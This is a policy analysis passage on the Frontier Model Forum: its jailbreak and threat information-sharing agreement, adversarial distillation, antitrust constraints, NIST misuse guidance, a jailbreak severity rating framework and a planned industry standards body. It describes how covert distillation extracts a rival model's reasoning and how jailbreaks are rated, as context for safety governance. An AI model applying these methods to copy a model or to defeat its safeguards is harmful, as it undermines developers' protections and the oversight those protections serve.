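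The Fund's second round drew more than 100 proposals for 11 grants, but researchers it turned down could apply elsewhere. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that its Alignment Project has £27 million for research and has announced 60 grants. OpenAI alone contributed £5.6 million to that project, more than the Fund's entire second round. But the Alignment Project supports research on making AI systems behave as intended, which overlaps with only some of the Fund's subjects. Small university projects on cybersecurity were probably among those that depended most on the Fund.

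### The information-sharing agreement

All the Forum's member companies signed the agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work with their technical experts and lawyers. Sharing is voluntary. The Forum had already tried out briefings based on material that members were publishing, such as jailbreaks found by Anthropic and OpenAI's reports on malicious users, and had alerted researchers at the other companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information. The last column below adds a likely reason why a company might hesitate to give each kind to a competitor:

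| Category | Examples | Possible reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks; corrupted training data | Exposes weaknesses in a product |
| Threats | Attackers' identities and methods; signs of unauthorized access | May reveal information about customers |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to assist with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously | May reveal what an unreleased model can do |

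Only members may receive this information, and only for purposes related to safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including detecting attacks, testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. A company may also use shared information to generate training data that corrects a known safety gap. The brief does not explain how anyone would check that a company had kept to these uses.

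The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had shared information in the covered areas, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on how models should respond to prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. In May 2026, it claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it has not described any of them or given the number of warnings. FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 give some reason to doubt the claim, since known types of attack still worked on a Google model.

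Governments and civil society are still outside the arrangement, although the Forum's founding mandate covered sharing with both. In February 2026 the Forum planned a trial with other AI companies, and in May it was still exploring how to include governments. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, it said it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It argues that companies would share less if taking part could trigger a duty to report to a regulator. This is plausible, and confidential systems in other industries rest on similar reasoning. However, the arrangement also means that six companies can know about a serious weakness before any public authority does.

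### Adversarial distillation

Adversarial distillation shows how hard it can be to separate safety from commercial interest. Developers often train smaller, cheaper models on the outputs of their own larger ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, published on February 23, 2026, covers people who do this covertly with another company's model, often in breach of that company's terms of use. They might send the model thousands of difficult science questions, collect its answers and reasoning, and train their own model on them. They might also ask it to correct a draft solution or explain how it grades one, because its responses reveal how it reasons.

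The Forum argues that copying a model is a safety risk because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. A model trained on another model's programming work could become good at finding software flaws without learning to refuse requests for help with attacks. If its developer released it openly, anyone could use it without the original company's monitoring.

*The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans on April 6 to share information through the Forum about attempted theft linked to China. FDD treats this mainly as industrial espionage and reports that the companies would detect such attempts and report them publicly. This is the clearest outside account of a specific use of the Forum's channel, but it describes a plan and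 does not establish that the companies exchanged warnings or that a warning stopped anyone.

The exchange probably serves both the public and the companies. If one developer identifies a network of fake accounts, the others can look for the same pattern, which could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. Sharing this information would also protect expensive models from cheaper competitors. But if a rival copied a model without permission and added good safeguards, much of the safety harm would disappear while the commercial harm remained. The Forum's distinction between authorized and adversarial distillation depends largely on permission, so it follows the companies' commercial rights more closely than the danger of the resulting model. Its brief also includes no measurement of how much less safe distilled models are.

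IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls industry defenses against distillation "necessary, but insufficient" and argues for government action. It notes that large-scale distillation still takes substantial computing power, so export controls on chips could limit it.

### Antitrust law and outside checks

Antitrust law restricts what the members can do together. Competitors may generally exchange technical warnings, but sharing details of prices, customers or product plans could help them avoid competing. A joint decision to refuse service to a particular customer could also be unlawful, even if each company had good reason to refuse on its own. Members therefore take less legal risk in responding to distillation if they share the signs of an attack and let each company decide what to do about the account.

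The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance, but it evidently considers the legal limits on sharing unclear. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee in June, Meserole (2026) said that companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Companies unsure of the law may withhold useful warnings, and they also have an acceptable reason to withhold information they would prefer to keep anyway.

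Outsiders cannot tell which of these is happening. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear exactly how the agreement was being implemented and used. The Forum's later updates omit how many warnings each company sent, how quickly the others received them, and how often a recipient changed a model or safeguard as a result. It is also unclear whether any member has warned the others about a dangerous capability before releasing the model. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category, and the number of warnings that led to a fix, without revealing a jailbreak or identifying a customer.

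## Influence on government standards and the Forum's changing role

The Forum's influence on official guidance is easier to study than its influence on companies' private decisions, because governments publish their draft standards and the Forum publishes its comments on them. However, a draft can match a Forum request without having been influenced by it.

### The US guidance on misuse

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, drafted voluntary guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, for example to develop a biological weapon or attack computer networks. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) sent its comments on September 9. It praised the draft's attention to security and its acknowledgment that misuse is hard to measure, then asked for more detail on four points. The institute's next version, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing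 Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out in January:

| What the Forum asked for | What the January 2025 draft contains |
|---|---|
| An explicit statement on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow | The term "marginal risk", both in the scope and in the advice on risk assessment |
| An explanation of which outside experts count, and whether this means scientists specifically | An endnote listing scientific research, biosecurity, law enforcement, national security and biodefense |
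| A clearer warning that publishing too much about tests can help attackers | Advice to disclose as much as is possible without endangering the public |
| A clearer distinction between a model and the complete system built around it | Advice to test the model with and without safeguards and inside products, but no glossary entry separating the two |

The Forum's comments and the second draft match most closely on marginal risk. In the first draft, the institute had already told developers to compare the help a model gives an attacker with the attacker's other options, but the Forum wanted it to say whether this meant a marginal-risk approach. In the second draft, the institute said that its guidelines cover "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces" and called this marginal risk. The definition matters to developers because a model that only repeats what a search engine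 can find adds little risk by this measure. The Forum noted that absolute risk may be a better measure for some other harms, such as bias.

However, the institute credits the term to a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another US agency, and to a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. The Forum had quoted the same NTIA report in its letter. The Forum's request may have prompted the institute to use the term, but the institute could easily have taken it from NTIA on its own.

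The Forum suggested that developers let outsiders check some of their test prompts and data and keep the rest hidden. In its second draft, the institute similarly asks developers to document "a representative subset" of the data behind each evaluation. But it kept the advice that had concerned the Forum, which was to describe each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The Forum had also emphasized the expertise of biologists with laboratory experience, while the institute's list of expertise is much broader.

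The second draft has more than 100 endnotes. Several cite documents from the Forum's members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but none cites the Forum, which was summarizing those companies' practice. The institute had reason to know of the Forum's work, both from the Forum's own letter and from the comments of the AI Alliance. The Alliance argued for the value of open models and recommended that NIST build on several existing frameworks, including the Forum's best practices for safety evaluations.

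The new version also reflected requests from other commenters. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes in line with its earlier feedback, such as more detail on timelines. When many organizations ask an agency for clearer guidance, almost any careful revision will partly satisfy each of them. The overlap between the guidance and the Forum's requests is therefore at best weak evidence of the Forum's influence, especially since the guidance does not cite the Forum.

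This comparison covers only one set of voluntary guidelines, so it does not show whether the Forum influenced the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

### From safety to security

The Forum's first dealings with the US government were about safety. In February 2024 it became a founding member of the AI Safety Institute's consortium of outside organizations. It submitted two formal comments that year, both to the institute, and the second was about the safety of chemical and biological AI models.

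The Frontier Model Forum's later submissions follow the change in US policy, according to its list of publications. In March 2025 it responded to the government's request for views on its AI Action Plan, and that September it commented on NIST's outline for a standard on testing and evaluation. By March 2026 it was advising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, on the security of AI agents. In June 2026 it testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection.

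The government chose most of these subjects by asking for comments on them, so the Forum appears to have adapted to a new agenda rather than set one. It also had its own reasons to change, because models were becoming more useful to hackers and its members had begun to share warnings about threats. Its narrow mandate already focused on weapons and cyberattacks, so it could keep working with officials who had lost interest in the broader language of AI safety.

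The Forum's requests also changed. In 2024 it told the government how guidance for developers could be clearer. In 2026 Meserole also asked Congress to clarify the legal limits on what members may share with one another, which the members themselves needed. Both are ordinary work for an industry association. Neither the comments nor the testimony shows that officials acted on the Forum's advice or requests.

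### The jailbreak rating framework

In November 2026 the Forum proposed something closer to a technical standard, a method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. Some jailbreaks produce answers of little practical use, while others could seriously help an attacker break into computer systems. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* argues that without a common scale, organizations may rate the same jailbreak differently and fix minor problems before serious ones. Ferreira compares the proposal to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank software flaws.

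Assessors give each jailbreak four scores, which together determine its tier. The scores closely match the four in a draft that Anthropic published about four months earlier. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on that draft on July 3.

| The Forum's score | Anthropic's name for it | What Anthropic's version measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools |
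| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | How little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack |
| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique |

The Forum's announcement does not explain how the scores combine, and its rule may differ from the one in Anthropic's draft. In that draft, assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated level 0 regardless of its other scores. Assessors can raise the final level, for instance if the developer cannot quickly fix the problem, but they cannot lower it.

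Anthropic illustrates its method with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same model behavior today would provide no gain, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

The Forum had asked NIST to adopt this marginal-risk approach. It has the same drawback as a moving baseline for biosafety thresholds, because ratings can fall while the total help available to attackers grows. The ratings would still help a security team decide what to fix first.

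The Forum's framework probably grew out of Anthropic's draft. Anthropic wanted its proposal to become an agreed standard, and the two sets of scores cover the same subjects in the same order. However, the Forum's announcement does not mention the draft, and Anthropic's representative thanks security experts from across the member companies. The biosafety threshold had a similar history.

The White House may also have had a part in this. Politico reported in June 2026 that the White House was working with Anthropic on a way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic said in its July draft that it had received feedback from the government, which fits that report. If the Forum built on that draft, officials helped shape an industry standard before the Forum adopted it. Any direct White House role in the Forum's version is unconfirmed.

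The Forum has not yet tested whether different assessors using the framework reach similar ratings, or whether those ratings reflect real differences in risk, but it plans to do both. It released the framework as a preliminary version and is accepting public comments until December 21, 2026.

Assessors could easily disagree. To score capability gain, they have to judge what an attacker could have done without the jailbreak, and to score ease of discovery, they have to guess what attackers already know. Their interests may also differ, since a company has a reason to give a low rating to a jailbreak of its own model, while the researcher who found it may want a high one. Drawing on his experience at FAR.AI, Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are. A shared scale could narrow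 those disputes, particularly if someone other than the developer applied it.

It would not force a company to fix anything. Gleave adds that developers decide when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee they will act on a finding. The Forum's announcement sets no deadline for fixing even the most serious jailbreaks.

### The dispute over self-regulation

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is an industry body that writes rules for its members and enforces them. The usual American model is FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas, who argues that AI companies should regulate each other, called the Forum a "proto-SRO", an early form of one. In Thomas's view, the Forum lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight.

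Three of the Forum's founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since started planning a separate standards body. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15, 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

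The companies based the plan on FINRA, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also differ from FINRA in an important way, because no government agency would oversee it:

| | The Forum | Planned Standards Authority | FINRA |
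|---|---|---|---|
| Authority under federal law | No | None reported | Yes |
| Mandatory membership | No | Undecided | Yes, for most US brokerage firms |
| Government oversight | No | No | Yes |
| Penalties | None in its published membership criteria | Not yet set out | Fines and expulsion |

The Authority, as reported, would therefore share most of the weaknesses that Thomas found in the Forum. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. According to 李's Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public and private body. The effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top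 AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

There is a reasonable case for going ahead without the government. The companies know their models better than regulators do, and they could agree on tests while Congress and the White House remain stuck. An independent auditor with a recognized certificate would also be better than a company assessing itself. If the government later wanted to make the standards compulsory, it could start from the existing ones.

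Critics doubt that companies will restrain themselves when restraint is expensive. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI, and that 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight in the same week as the news about the Authority. According to 李, some people in the industry also worry that the Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who might have little say in its standards. The planners do not expect to include Meta or most open-model developers in the first round of assessments. They could apply the standards to these developers later if their models become capable enough, even though the three companies would have written the standards without their help.

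In the same account, a person who had worked with the Forum said more generally that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organization, which does not necessarily solve the problem. The criticism applies to the Forum as much as to its possible successor.

The White House has also worked with companies directly. In September 2026, six companies signed its Joint Commitment, including two important companies that do not belong to the Forum, xAI and Nvidia.

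### Why the companies did not use the Forum

One explanation for the new Authority is that the Forum was too weak. The Forum had already published papers on two of the Authority's main subjects: a technical report on third-party assessments in August 2025 and a brief on incident reporting in May 2026. The companies apparently wanted an organization that could turn such papers into common rules, and perhaps run tests itself. The Forum could not do much testing with $3 million in annual revenue.

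The evidence is stronger for the other explanation, that the founders never meant the Forum to enforce rules. None of its three mandates mentions enforcement, and its members control its board. The founders could have given it more power at any time in three years by agreeing to binding membership terms, even without a new law, so its weakness is largely their choice.

The Forum can fairly be judged on its standards work, because supporting the development of standards is one of its mandates and a voluntary standard needs no power to punish. Its results are modest. NIST's second draft partly matched the Forum's requests without citing it, and the Forum's jailbreak framework is still a first version.

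The Forum's membership may also have made it unsuitable. Meta held a seat on its board, according to the most recent annual report, and Meta's chief executive opposed the proposed standards body. Giving the Forum new powers might therefore have required Meta's agreement. A separate organization avoids this problem and could have more independent leaders. The candidates under discussion included former US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and, as a possible scientific adviser, METR founder Beth Barnes, although the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list.

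The September reports describe no role for the Forum in the Authority. They also do not explain how the Authority would divide testing with CAISI, which already tests some models but may lack the resources to test them all. The Forum could keep running its research fund and its exchange of warnings, since neither is among the Authority's reported tasks. Its standards work is more vulnerable, because the Authority would do much of the same work with the backing of three of the Forum's four founders.
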